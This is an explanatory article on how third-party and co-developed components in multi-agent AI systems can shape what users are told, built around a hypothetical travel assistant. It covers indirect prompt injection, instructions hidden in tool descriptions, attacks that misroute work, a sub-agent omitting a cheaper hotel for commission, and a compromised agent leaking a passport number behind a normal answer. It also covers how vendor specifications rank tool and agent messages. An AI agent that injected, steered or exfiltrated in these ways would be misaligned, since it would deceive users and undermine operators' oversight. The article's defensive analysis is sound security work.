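# How third-party and co-developed components can take control of what a multi-agent AI system tells its user

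## What is an orchestrated agent system, and who builds its parts?

An orchestrated agent system is an AI assistant in which one central agent, the orchestrator, runs several others. The orchestrator splits the user's request into pieces, passes some to other agents and ordinary programs, and writes one answer from the results. Developers use this design for research, coding and other jobs with many steps. Other companies often build or help build some of the parts. For example, a travel company may take its hotel search from a booking firm and develop its payment step with a bank. The customer still sees one chat window, but what appears there can depend on firms they have never heard of.

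### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it produces only text. If a user asks it to rearrange a meeting, it lists the steps, and the user must "become its hands" and carry them out, as Granados wrote in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026).

Tools remove that limit. A tool is a program that the model can call by name, such as a web search or a database query. To call one, the model outputs a short structured request as text. Other software, called the harness, runs the program and returns the result to the model as more text. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, describes the harness as a loop that runs the model, carries out any tool calls it returns, and eventually ends the work. The glossary defines an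 agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent also keeps track of its state over many turns, follows a plan, and can message other agents as well as call tools.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs. A well-trained model can still fail its user if the harness is badly configured or a tool is too permissive. An orchestrator calls other agents, known as sub-agents, to do part of the work, and each one adds its own model, harness and tools.

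### How a request travels

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant. The company wrote the orchestrator and a flight-search tool that queries airlines' listings. An outside booking firm built the hotel agent, and the company and a bank built the payment agent together. A customer asks the assistant to book a flight to Lisbon in May and a quiet hotel near the river.

The harness first assembles a text from the company's standing instructions, a description of each available component and the customer's message. The model reads this and outputs a call to the flight-search tool. The harness runs the search, adds the fares to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a plain-language message asking the hotel agent for quiet hotels near the river on certain dates. The hotel agent runs its own loop, which the orchestrator can't see, and sends back three hotels with a few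 sentences on each. The harness adds these to the text too. Once the customer has agreed to a price, the orchestrator sends a request to the payment agent, gets a confirmation, and writes the reply that the customer reads.

By the end, the company's rules, the customer's wishes, the airlines' fare notes and the booking firm's hotel descriptions are all in one long text, and the customer has seen very little of it. Writing about how to test agents, Anthropic describes a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" and distinguishes this message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. The gap between message and outcome is wider in the travel assistant, because the orchestrator may have only the payment agent's report as evidence.

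Such reports can change what the system does next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents exchange, which is the content the user wanted, from the metadata, which consists of status reports, error messages and progress updates. In a hotel search, the hotel names are data and a notice that the search has timed out is metadata. The orchestrator may respond to that notice by retrying, calling a different agent or tool, or giving up. This ability to adapt is a major reason people build such systems. It also lets a component influence the control flow, which is the choice and order of the agents and tools that the system calls, without changing the answer itself.

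*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a system as a triple *M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*). *A* is the set of agents. *H* is a tree with the orchestrator, *A*₀, at its root, and each edge means that the upper agent may call the lower one. *T* is the set of all tools, formed by combining the individual agents' sets *T*₀, *T*₁ and so on. The user interacts only with *A*₀. In the travel assistant, *A*₁ is the hotel agent and *A*₂ is the payment agent, so *H* = {(*A*₀, *A*₁), (*A*₀, *A*₂)}. *T*₀ contains the flight search. *T*₁ contains whatever tools the booking firm has given its hotel agent, which nobody at the travel company can list.

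Peters-Gill and colleagues add that each sub-agent treats its caller as its user, while its reply returns to the caller much as a tool's result would. The orchestrator therefore treats a sentence from the hotel agent as a result to consider, but if it copies that sentence into a request to the payment agent, the payment agent treats it as part of the user's instruction. Their description covers the agent-as-tool arrangement, in which every reply goes back to the caller. Other systems use a handoff, after which the sub-agent talks to the user directly. Some designs have no orchestrator, such as the round robin that Triedman and colleagues tested, where agents take turns in an order that the developer set in advance.

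### Instructions and data in one stream

A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database by using a parameterised query, which sends the customer's input separately from the command so that the database engine never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent to this separation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model therefore handles the company's rules and a stranger's hotel review through the same prediction process.

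This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which someone writes text to make a model follow instructions it should not. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts them in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working, and the model then acts for someone other than its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes how an attacker can also make an unwanted action look necessary for an agent's own task, instead of just commanding it.

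To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark which parts of the text are data, and run detectors over incoming content. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but he objects that they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. He argues that prompt injection may therefore never have the kind of complete fix that parameterised queries gave databases. His argument is about guarantees rather than how often attacks succeed, since a model could resist nearly every attack in a test and still not guarantee the separation that a database does.

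### The two connection standards

An orchestrator can only call a component if the two agree on a format. Two public standards now do much of this work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application the user runs, called the host, creates a client for each connection, and each client talks to one server, which offers tools. According to the MCP documentation, the host controls permissions and consent and gathers the context from all its clients, so text from unrelated servers can reach the same model.

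The Model Context Protocol documentation page *Tools* (2026) describes how a model uses tools provided by a server. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does and a schema (a formal list of the inputs it accepts), and may also have a schema for the output. The model uses this information to choose a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, which can contain text, images, audio or links. If a call fails for a reason the model could fix, such as a date in the past, the client should pass the error text to the model so it can try again.

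Programmers read a tool description as documentation, and the model reads it when choosing what to call. Whoever builds the server writes the description, and it can reach the model before anyone has called the tool. Servers can also attach annotations, for instance that a tool only reads data. In March the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stressed that annotations are hints, not guaranteed to match the tool's behaviour, and that clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host decides which servers to trust. The Model Context Protocol specification also requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles.

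Agent2Agent (A2A) covers the other kind of connection, in which one agent delegates a task to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations backed it by the time it joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives its name, provider, skills and address. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send it a task. The first stable version of the standard, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let a caller verify cryptographically whose card it is reading, but not whether the listed skills are accurate.

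A2A is designed on the assumption that the agent at the other end is opaque. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the caller does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The caller sees a card, a task identifier, the states the task passes through and whatever the agent sends back. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other, which is useful to a booking firm that wants to protect its ranking method. It also gives the orchestrator few ways to check how the hotel agent chose its three hotels.

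The A2A specification gives every message one of two roles, "user" or "agent". In Ghumare's sample code, the calling program labels its own message "user", so a request from an orchestrator can arrive under the same label as a request from a person, which can affect how much weight the request carries.

### Who controls a component

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes among agent deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, users, and "third party entities" such as merchants whose sites an agent visits. Unlike those merchants, a third-party component is part of the system, because the operator has chosen to rely on it and the orchestrator uses its output directly.

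For security, it is more useful to know who controls a component's instructions, model, hosting and later updates than who wrote its code, though the labels "first-party", "co-developed" and "third-party" seem to describe authorship. In the travel assistant, control might be divided as follows.

| Part | Instructions or code | Model | Hosting | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (first-party) | Travel company | Travel company's choice | Travel company | Travel company |
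| Flight-search tool (first-party) | Travel company | None | Travel company | Travel company; airlines change the listings |
| Hotel agent (third-party) | Booking firm | Booking firm's choice | Booking firm | Booking firm, at any time |
| Payment agent (co-developed) | Both, to an agreed specification | Bank's choice | Bank | Bank, within the agreement |

The payment agent shows why co-developed components are hard to classify. The travel company helped write the agent's instructions and may have tested it thoroughly before launch. But the agent runs on the bank's machines, and if the bank later replaces the model, those tests will no longer cover the component in use. In another partnership, the operator might host code that the partner wrote, which would also count as co-development but carry a different risk.

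Some such partnerships are already public. The Agentic AI Foundation says Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, to agents inside other companies' apps. Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can start messages and calls by asking the assistant. Google Cloud and PayPal are working together on purchases in which a shopping agent deals with a merchant's agent. The foundation doesn't say who controls the instructions or updates in each case, which a user or auditor would need to know.

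Updates can invalidate an earlier review. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and servers that support change notifications should send them to clients that have requested them. But these notifications concern the list, which looks the same if the program behind a tool starts to behave differently while the tool's description stays unchanged.

### Hostile builders, outsiders' text and commercial interest

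A component can push the final answer away from what the user wanted for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the builder is hostile. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that an agent cannot distinguish from a legitimate one and that hides instructions in its tool descriptions. An attacker who breaks into an honest firm's system gains a similar, perhaps better, position, since the firm already has a good reputation and a signed card. Chu also warns that a compromised sub-agent can spread an attack through agents' trust in one another.

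Probably more often, the builder is honest and the component passes on text that somebody else wrote. Triedman and colleagues assume in their threat model that every agent is benign and that the attacker controls only a file or web page that one of them reads. The booking firm's hotel agent, for example, might quote a description in which a hotel owner has hidden instructions. The travel company's own flight-search tool is open to the same problem, even though it was built in-house, because airlines write the listings it returns.

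An honest builder may also have a commercial interest of its own. Suppose the booking firm earns a higher commission from some hotels, and its agent lists those first and describes them more warmly. Every sentence may be true, but the firm's revenue has still shaped the advice the customer receives. This is not prompt injection, because the agent is working as its builder intended and there is no hidden instruction for a detector to find. Builders have a similar incentive when they write agent cards. A routing agent may read the example requests on a card when it decides where to send work, and Ghumare tells developers that these examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". This advice does not prove that existing cards mislead, but it shows that builders have a reason to write for the model that chooses between agents.

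### The confused deputy

In the cases that involve injected text, the attacker usually cannot do the damage directly and gets a trusted program to do it instead. This is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at the computing company Tymshare.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and the billing information was lost.

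The compiler drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved it, because there were other sensitive files and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

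Triedman and colleagues apply the idea to sub-agents. An orchestrator relies on its sub-agents to report accurately on their work, so an outsider's request included in a report looks like a trusted agent's finding. David C goes further, calling language models "inherently confusable". A conventional deputy can have its authorities separated, as Hardy proposed, but a model that takes all its text in one stream will remain open to confusion, so David C advises designers to limit what it can do once confused. He also cites a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's.

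Applied strictly, the rule would stop the travel assistant from doing its job. After reading the hotel agent's reply, the orchestrator would have no more power than the booking firm, so it could not have the payment agent charge the customer's card, even though the customer asked it to book one of those hotels. The rule would need an exception for the purchase, perhaps a confirmation from the customer. But the customer would be confirming a description that the orchestrator wrote partly from the hotel agent's text. The orchestrator can also address the customer in the travel company's name, a power that no list of file or payment permissions would include. If the booking firm's preferred sentence appears in the orchestrator's reply to the customer, it carries the travel company's authority, whether or not the customer pays for anything.

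## By what routes can a component's words reach the user?

A component's words can reach the user by five routes, and only some of them pass through the orchestrator. After a handoff, the component writes to the user directly. In a relay, the system passes the component's reply on unchanged. In synthesis, the orchestrator rewrites one or more replies as its own answer. In selection, which happens earlier, the text describing a component influences whether the orchestrator calls it. Some components also supply interface elements, such as cards and buttons, that appear in the chat window. The routes differ in what an operator can catch before the user reads it, because whichever part of the system writes last has the final chance to correct the text.

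### Degrees of control

A component can leave something out of the answer the user sees, choose how to frame what it includes, insert something the user didn't ask for, or replace the answer entirely. Suppose three hotels in Lisbon fit the user's request, at €110, €135 and €145 a night, and the booking firm would rather not sell the cheapest.

| Degree of control | What the customer reads | What would expose it |
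|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | Two hotels, at €135 and €145 | Another list of hotels for the same dates |
| Framing | All three, with the €110 hotel called "basic" and the €145 one "a favourite" | The hotels' own listings and reviews |
| Inserting | All three, plus a recommendation for the firm's travel insurance | The customer's original request |
| Replacing | No hotels, only a message to finish the booking on the firm's own site | The customer's original request |

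The table is ordered from least to most control over the visible text, not by harm. Leaving out a hotel may harm the customer more than adding an unwanted line about insurance, and it is harder to notice because an omission leaves no text to inspect.

### Handoff: the component writes to the user

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide to building with its Agents SDK (a software kit for agents), tells developers to decide first "who owns the final user-facing answer". In a handoff, the specialist agent owns it. In the guide's example, a triage agent passes customers to a billing agent or a refund agent, which takes over that part of the conversation. LangChain, which makes another widely used kit, describes the same pattern, in which each agent can hand the conversation to another or respond to the user itself.

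If the travel assistant handed its customer to the booking firm's hotel agent, that agent could ask about breakfast, recommend a hotel and answer the customer's doubts about the price, all inside the travel company's chat window. The orchestrator would not rewrite any of its messages. The hotel agent could exercise all four degrees of control, and it would have several turns to do so.

Operators can still check the text automatically, using what OpenAI's kit calls guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that these don't run everywhere. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. After a handoff that agent is the specialist, so a check attached only to the orchestrator's output would not run on the specialist's reply. The developer can fix this by attaching the check to the specialist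 as well. This is easy in OpenAI's example, where one program defines all the agents, but the travel company cannot configure an agent that runs on the booking firm's servers. It could only inspect the messages on their way to the customer, and only if they pass through its own harness.

The operator can also limit what the component learns. OpenAI's kit lets the operator filter the conversation history passed on in a handoff. The filter could remove, for example, the customer's remark to the orchestrator that they could pay up to €150 if necessary. The hotel agent doesn't need that remark to find quiet hotels near the river, and might use it to promote more expensive ones.

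### Relay: the reply passes through unchanged

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered both relay and synthesis when it added multi-agent collaboration to its Bedrock Agents service in December 2024. AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes two modes. In supervisor mode, the orchestrator (the "supervisor") breaks down the request, consults sub-agents and processes their responses. In supervisor with routing mode, it first tries to send a simple request to one relevant sub-agent, "whose response is then forwarded to the user". Complex or ambiguous requests go back to supervisor mode. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, says the routed sub-agent responds to the user without the supervisor's involvement.

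An assistant in routing mode can therefore use different routes from one question to the next. A request for a quiet hotel might go straight to the hotel agent and back, while a request for a flight and a hotel under €600 would get a synthesised answer. The two replies could look alike to the customer. The sub-agent may not have written all of a relayed reply, since AWS allowed sub-agents to have their own sub-agents, up to a soft limit of three layers.

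AWS closed this service, now called Agents Classic, to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, its successor, AgentCore, supports the supervisor pattern by presenting agents as tools, but routing mode is "not straightforward today". Developers who want routing mode must write their own code for it.

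In other kits, developers can turn on relay through a setting. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK runs a tool and has the model turn the result into a final response. A developer can instead choose "stop_on_first_tool", which makes the first tool's output the final response without further processing by the model. If that tool is a sub-agent, the sub-agent writes the answer, even in the agent-as-tool arrangement.

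Developers have reasons unrelated to security to let a component answer the user directly. In *How to make a sub-agent to respond to the user's question*, a thread on LangChain's forum, DataNoob0723 asked how to do this, and a reply suggested three ways to keep the supervisor from rewriting long outputs. One was to stream the sub-agent's text to the screen as it is produced, which the reply recommended for speed. Direct answers can also improve quality. LangChain compared several designs on Tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found that a "swarm" of agents slightly outperformed a design in which only a supervisor could respond to the user. LangChain attributed the gap to the "translation" the supervisor does when it restates its sub-agents' replies.

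Relay does make auditing easier, because the user sees the component's exact words and an auditor can use a log to establish who wrote them. The operator can also run a detector on the message, or compare its prices with a database, before delivering it. Streaming weakens this safeguard because the customer may read the first sentence before the last one has been checked.

### Synthesis: the orchestrator writes last

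In one design, the orchestrator calls agents as tools and writes the final answer itself. OpenAI recommends this when the orchestrator should combine the results or when a specialist agent has a limited job, such as summarising a text.

Whether an agent synthesises a component's output or relays it can depend on one instruction in the agent's prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation for sub-agents in Claude Code, its coding agent, the parent agent receives a sub-agent's final report and may summarise it for the user. A developer who wants the user to see the report verbatim has to say so in the parent agent's prompt. The model may follow that instruction imperfectly, whereas OpenAI's "stop_on_first_tool" setting doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

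When the orchestrator rewrites a component's text, it can remove the insurance pitch or describe the €110 hotel in the same neutral terms as the others, but it can only work with what it has received. Anthropic explains that in Claude's sub-agent design, a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the parent. This limits how much text the parent has to process, which is one of the main benefits of using sub-agents. It also means that if a hotel search finds three hotels and the sub-agent reports only two, the parent has no sign of the third.

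Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has scanned a sub-agent's final message for instruction-like patterns before the parent reads it. For example, it neutralises text that imitates the system's own control tags. This kind of scan targets injected commands, so it would not flag two accurate hotel entries.

Hostile text can also survive the rewriting. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested attacks on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. In one attack, a compromised agent's output corrupted the way the orchestrator combined results. They tried it 50 times on each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the highest success rate was 28%. All three models date from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. It also measures how often an agent acted outside its permitted scope rather than how often a user would have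 read a wrong answer.

### Selection: descriptions decide who gets asked

A component can reply only after the orchestrator chooses it, usually by reading its description. Anthropic says that Claude uses a sub-agent's description field to decide whether to call it. Bedrock's supervisor works similarly. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* tells developers to describe each agent's role in natural language and to minimize overlap between roles. Its example is a mortgage assistant that sends questions about existing loans to one agent and questions about new loans to another.

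In both of those systems, the developer who assembles the agents writes the descriptions, but with MCP tools and A2A agent cards, the component's builder writes them. The booking firm could describe its agent as suitable for "any question about a trip to Lisbon" and start receiving questions about restaurants and airport transfers. The customer would read that agent's answers without ever seeing the description that led the system to choose it. Who writes the final wording of those answers depends on whether a handoff, a relay or a synthesis follows.

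OpenAI restricts how apps that run inside ChatGPT can describe their tools. A tool's description must not favour or disparage other apps, try to influence the model to pick it over another app's tools, or recommend using it beyond what the user intended. Builders should also avoid promotional or comparative names, such as those with "best" or "official". OpenAI may reject an app if a tool's behaviour is unclear from its description.

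A reviewer can enforce much of this by reading the descriptions, because boasts, attacks on competitors and claims to cover every travel question are easy to see. It is harder to object to an accurate description that closely matches the phrases customers tend to use, since a builder could reasonably reply that a clear description is supposed to match requests. The operator can test for this by rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning and checking whether the orchestrator still picks the same component. A log of the available components and the ones the orchestrator called would show which were passed over.

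Attacks on this step have worked in tests. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, instructions hidden in tool descriptions or parameter definitions succeeded in 42% of attempts, and attacks meant to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent succeeded in 32%. The earlier caveats about old models and highest rates apply here too. An attacker who can pass off a false agent card as a trusted firm's would have a further advantage.

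### Interface elements: the component draws part of the screen

Components can now contribute interactive interfaces as well as text. In January 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) launched MCP Apps, the standard's first official extension, which lets a tool return an interface such as a form, a map or a dashboard. The application displays it inside the conversation in a sandboxed iframe, which isolates the component's code from the rest of the application. Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and Visual Studio Code were among the first to support MCP Apps. The booking firm could use it to show hotel cards with photographs and a "Book" button. The firm would write the layout and supply the data, so it would control everything inside the frame, whatever the orchestrator wrote above or below it.

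The model may then receive different information from what the user sees. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* separates a tool's result into "content", which is text for the model, and "structuredContent", which is data for the interface. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers, both the model and the interface receive "structuredContent", while a separate field called "_meta" goes to the interface and "never the model". The app's developer can also write a summary of the interface, which ChatGPT gives to the model when the interface loads so that the assistant doesn't describe what the user can already see. The orchestrator's information about the interface can therefore come from the firm that designed it.

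Developers can have harmless reasons to keep data from the model. Glama's *ChatGPT Widget Implementation Guide* includes notes from a developer whose search tool shows the user a list of results but gives the model only the number of results. The developer recommends telling the model plainly that it can't see the titles or sources, because otherwise it may invent them. This design saves space in the model's context, but an orchestrator that receives only the count can't notice if an item on the user's screen is misleading or if one is missing.

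A component's interface can also send words back to the model. An MCP app can send follow-up messages into the conversation or, in the launch announcement's words, "quietly update the model's context for later". In ChatGPT, an app's interface can ask ChatGPT to post a message that the component wrote. The extension's message format gives such a message the role "user", the same role as a question the user types. A hotel card could therefore affect an answer that the orchestrator writes several turns later, when the card has scrolled out of view.

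The extension's designers list four layers of protection. Besides running the interface in a sandbox, applications can review its template beforehand, log the messages it sends and require the user's approval for tool calls it starts. These measures work well against malicious code but less well against misleading content, partly because the application receives the template when it connects to the server, before any tool has run and returned data. A reviewer would see a hotel card with blank spaces for the name, photograph and price, and could not know which hotels would fill them. Some tools are also available only to the interface, so a customer could press "Show more" and receive further hotels without the model taking part.

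Smaller pieces of component-written text also reach the screen. ChatGPT lets builders supply status lines of up to 64 characters to display while a tool runs and after it finishes, which is enough room for a line such as "Checked every hotel in Lisbon". OpenAI notes that the annotations builders attach to their tools also influence how ChatGPT frames a tool call to the user.

### A steered choice made of true sentences

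The hotel example shows why controlling the last draft may not be enough. The customer asks for a quiet hotel near the river, and three hotels fit, at €110, €135 and €145 a night. The hotel agent finds all three but returns only the two more expensive ones. The orchestrator writes, "I found two quiet hotels near the river for your dates, at €135 and €145 a night." The customer picks the €135 hotel, and the payment agent charges the agreed price.

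A customer who would have taken the cheapest suitable hotel pays €25 a night more than necessary, or €75 over three nights. This happens even though every sentence the customer read was true, nobody injected an instruction, and the orchestrator broke no rules.

Let *F* be the set of hotels that fit the request and *R* the set that the component returns. Here *F* = {€110, €135, €145} and *R* = {€135, €145}. The orchestrator can choose and describe only hotels in *R*, so it cannot recover the €110 hotel by rewriting the component's answer, however carefully. A fact-checker that tests each statement about the hotels in *R* will find them all correct, because the component steers the user by leaving out the €110 hotel.

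An orchestrator might make matters worse by writing that the cheapest suitable hotel costs €135. That would be false, and the error would be the orchestrator's own, because it treated the hotel agent's list as complete. Writing "I found two" would avoid the error but wouldn't help the customer much. It would be more useful to say that the list came from one booking firm and that the assistant had not looked elsewhere.

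The missing hotel doesn't prove bad intent. The booking firm's agent may have left it out because the firm earns no commission on it, but the agent might also return only two results to every request, or have an old record that shows the hotel as full. The orchestrator receives the same two entries in each case, so the travel company would need information from outside the reply to tell which explanation is right. It could search another source for the same dates, or check many bookings to see whether low-commission hotels are missing more often than others. If the component is co-developed, the company could require in the specification that the agent return every match with its ranking.

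Most changes of route would not bring back the €110 hotel. A handoff or relay would present the other two hotels in the booking firm's words, synthesis would present them in the travel company's, and an interface would show them as two cards. Selection could bring back the €110 hotel if the orchestrator also asked a second hotel agent. However, AWS advises developers to minimise overlap between agents. This is sensible for getting requests to the right place, but it would discourage a developer from including a second hotel agent.

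### Attacks that leave the visible answer normal

Some attacks leave the answer alone and change something else the system does. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes attackers who interfere with an agent's reasoning or choice of tools but keep the final answer benign, so a check of the output alone finds nothing suspicious. In the travel assistant, a compromised agent might send the customer's passport number to a stranger while the customer receives a fair and complete list of all three hotels. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their catalogue of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it, so it is evidence that such attacks are conceivable but does not measure how often they succeed.

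An operator needs different records to catch the two problems. A log of tool calls would show the passport number going to an unfamiliar address, and strict permissions might have stopped it. The same log for the steered booking would show one hotel search, one reply and one authorised payment, all expected. To detect the steering, someone has to compare the answer with the options that were available.

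The two can also occur together, when misleading text persuades a person to approve a hidden action. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval screen that offers to "Update customer record" when the operation directly modifies a production database. In a multi-agent system, the screen may show the first agent's intended action but omit the payments or database changes that other agents will make as a result. If the hotel agent supplied the wording beside the travel assistant's "Confirm" button, the customer's consent would depend on the firm's description of what the button does.

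## How much authority do published rules give a tool's output and another agent's message?

The published rules give a tool's output no authority of its own, and those that cover another agent's reply treat it in much the same way. The orchestrator can use the facts in a reply, but it shouldn't carry out an instruction just because the reply contains one. A request from an orchestrator to a sub-agent usually has the authority of a user's request. These rules mostly concern whom a model should obey rather than whom it should believe, so an orchestrator could follow all of them and still tell the travel company's customer that only two hotels fit.

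### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. From top to bottom, the levels are:

1. Root: rules that come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. No message can override them, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing by default.
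2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, for instance by age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, such as the travel company.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application, such as the customer.
5. Guideline: OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has in effect lifted the guideline against swearing.
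6. No authority: tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, images or other untrusted material inside anyone's message.

The model first collects the instructions that might apply from the top five levels. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like a mistake. It treats instructions at the bottom level as information. If an airline's fare note asks AI models to put its flight first, the orchestrator should notice the request and still recommend whichever flight suits the customer.

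The model's own earlier messages share the bottom level of authority with a stranger's web page, so the levels can't measure reliability. The orchestrator can accept the hotel agent's price of €135 without following the agent's instructions.

A higher-level instruction can delegate authority to text at the lowest level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore any that affect substance. The quoted preferences are a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the line and refuse the discount.

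Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious harm. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should also consider how much the user knows about and controls the source. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

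Even explicit delegation has limits. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered them to include turning off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this is an odd thing for an IT department to want and check with the user before doing it.

None of this mentions a reply from another agent. The application gives each message a role, which the model can't change. OpenAI defines only five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The hotel agent's reply fits most naturally under "tool", since it comes back from a call to an outside program, and would then have no authority. But OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the travel company's developers put the reply in a user message without quotation marks, the booking firm's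 words would have the same authority as the customer's.

The 2025 version discusses sub-agents as something for the model to control. A model may not create them without authorisation. If it delegates work, it must ensure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the limits the user agreed, such as a maximum cost, and respect a request to stop. This is hard for an orchestrator whose hotel agent runs on another firm's servers, because it can send a budget and a stop request but has little means of checking that the agent complied.

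### The version of October 2026

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares it with the earlier text and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the five levels from root to guideline remain, and the chain of command now comes under the first value, faithfulness to human intent.

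Some of the changes affect delegation. Mowshowitz reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so an orchestrator can't have a sub-agent do what it may not do itself. OpenAI also made manipulation by third parties one of its three main categories of risk, whereas the 2025 text mentioned being misled by a third party only as one cause of a model pursuing the wrong goal. It moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The 2025 text listed delegating to a sub-agent as one of those side effects.

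A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how the model should use context, including tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, notes that preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If the customer has asked for the cheapest quiet hotel, the orchestrator should look for that, even if the hotel agent reports that the customer took expensive rooms on earlier trips.

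Those two articles and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) do not mention a separate level for other agents' messages. News summaries could easily omit this detail, so Mowshowitz's finding that the hierarchy has barely changed is better evidence that OpenAI has not added one.

Any version of the Spec also partly describes behaviour that OpenAI is still working towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models do not yet fully match it.

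### Anthropic's constitution

In 2026, Anthropic published its equivalent for its Claude models, a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the constitution is more explicit than OpenAI's document about other agents.

The constitution distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies that build on Claude) and users. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be a principal too. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user.

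When Claude directs other agents, it should treat their replies as it treats documents, search results and tool outputs. Any instructions in them are information and carry no authority. If the hotel agent's reply tells the orchestrator to book immediately, the orchestrator should note the request but decide what to do from the customer's and the travel company's instructions.

Anthropic also says that if an agent without the authority to approve something reports that a person has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report rather than as the approval itself, and check it where the consequences are serious. So if the hotel agent reports that the customer has accepted a non-refundable rate, the orchestrator should look for that acceptance in its own conversation with the customer before it contacts the payment agent.

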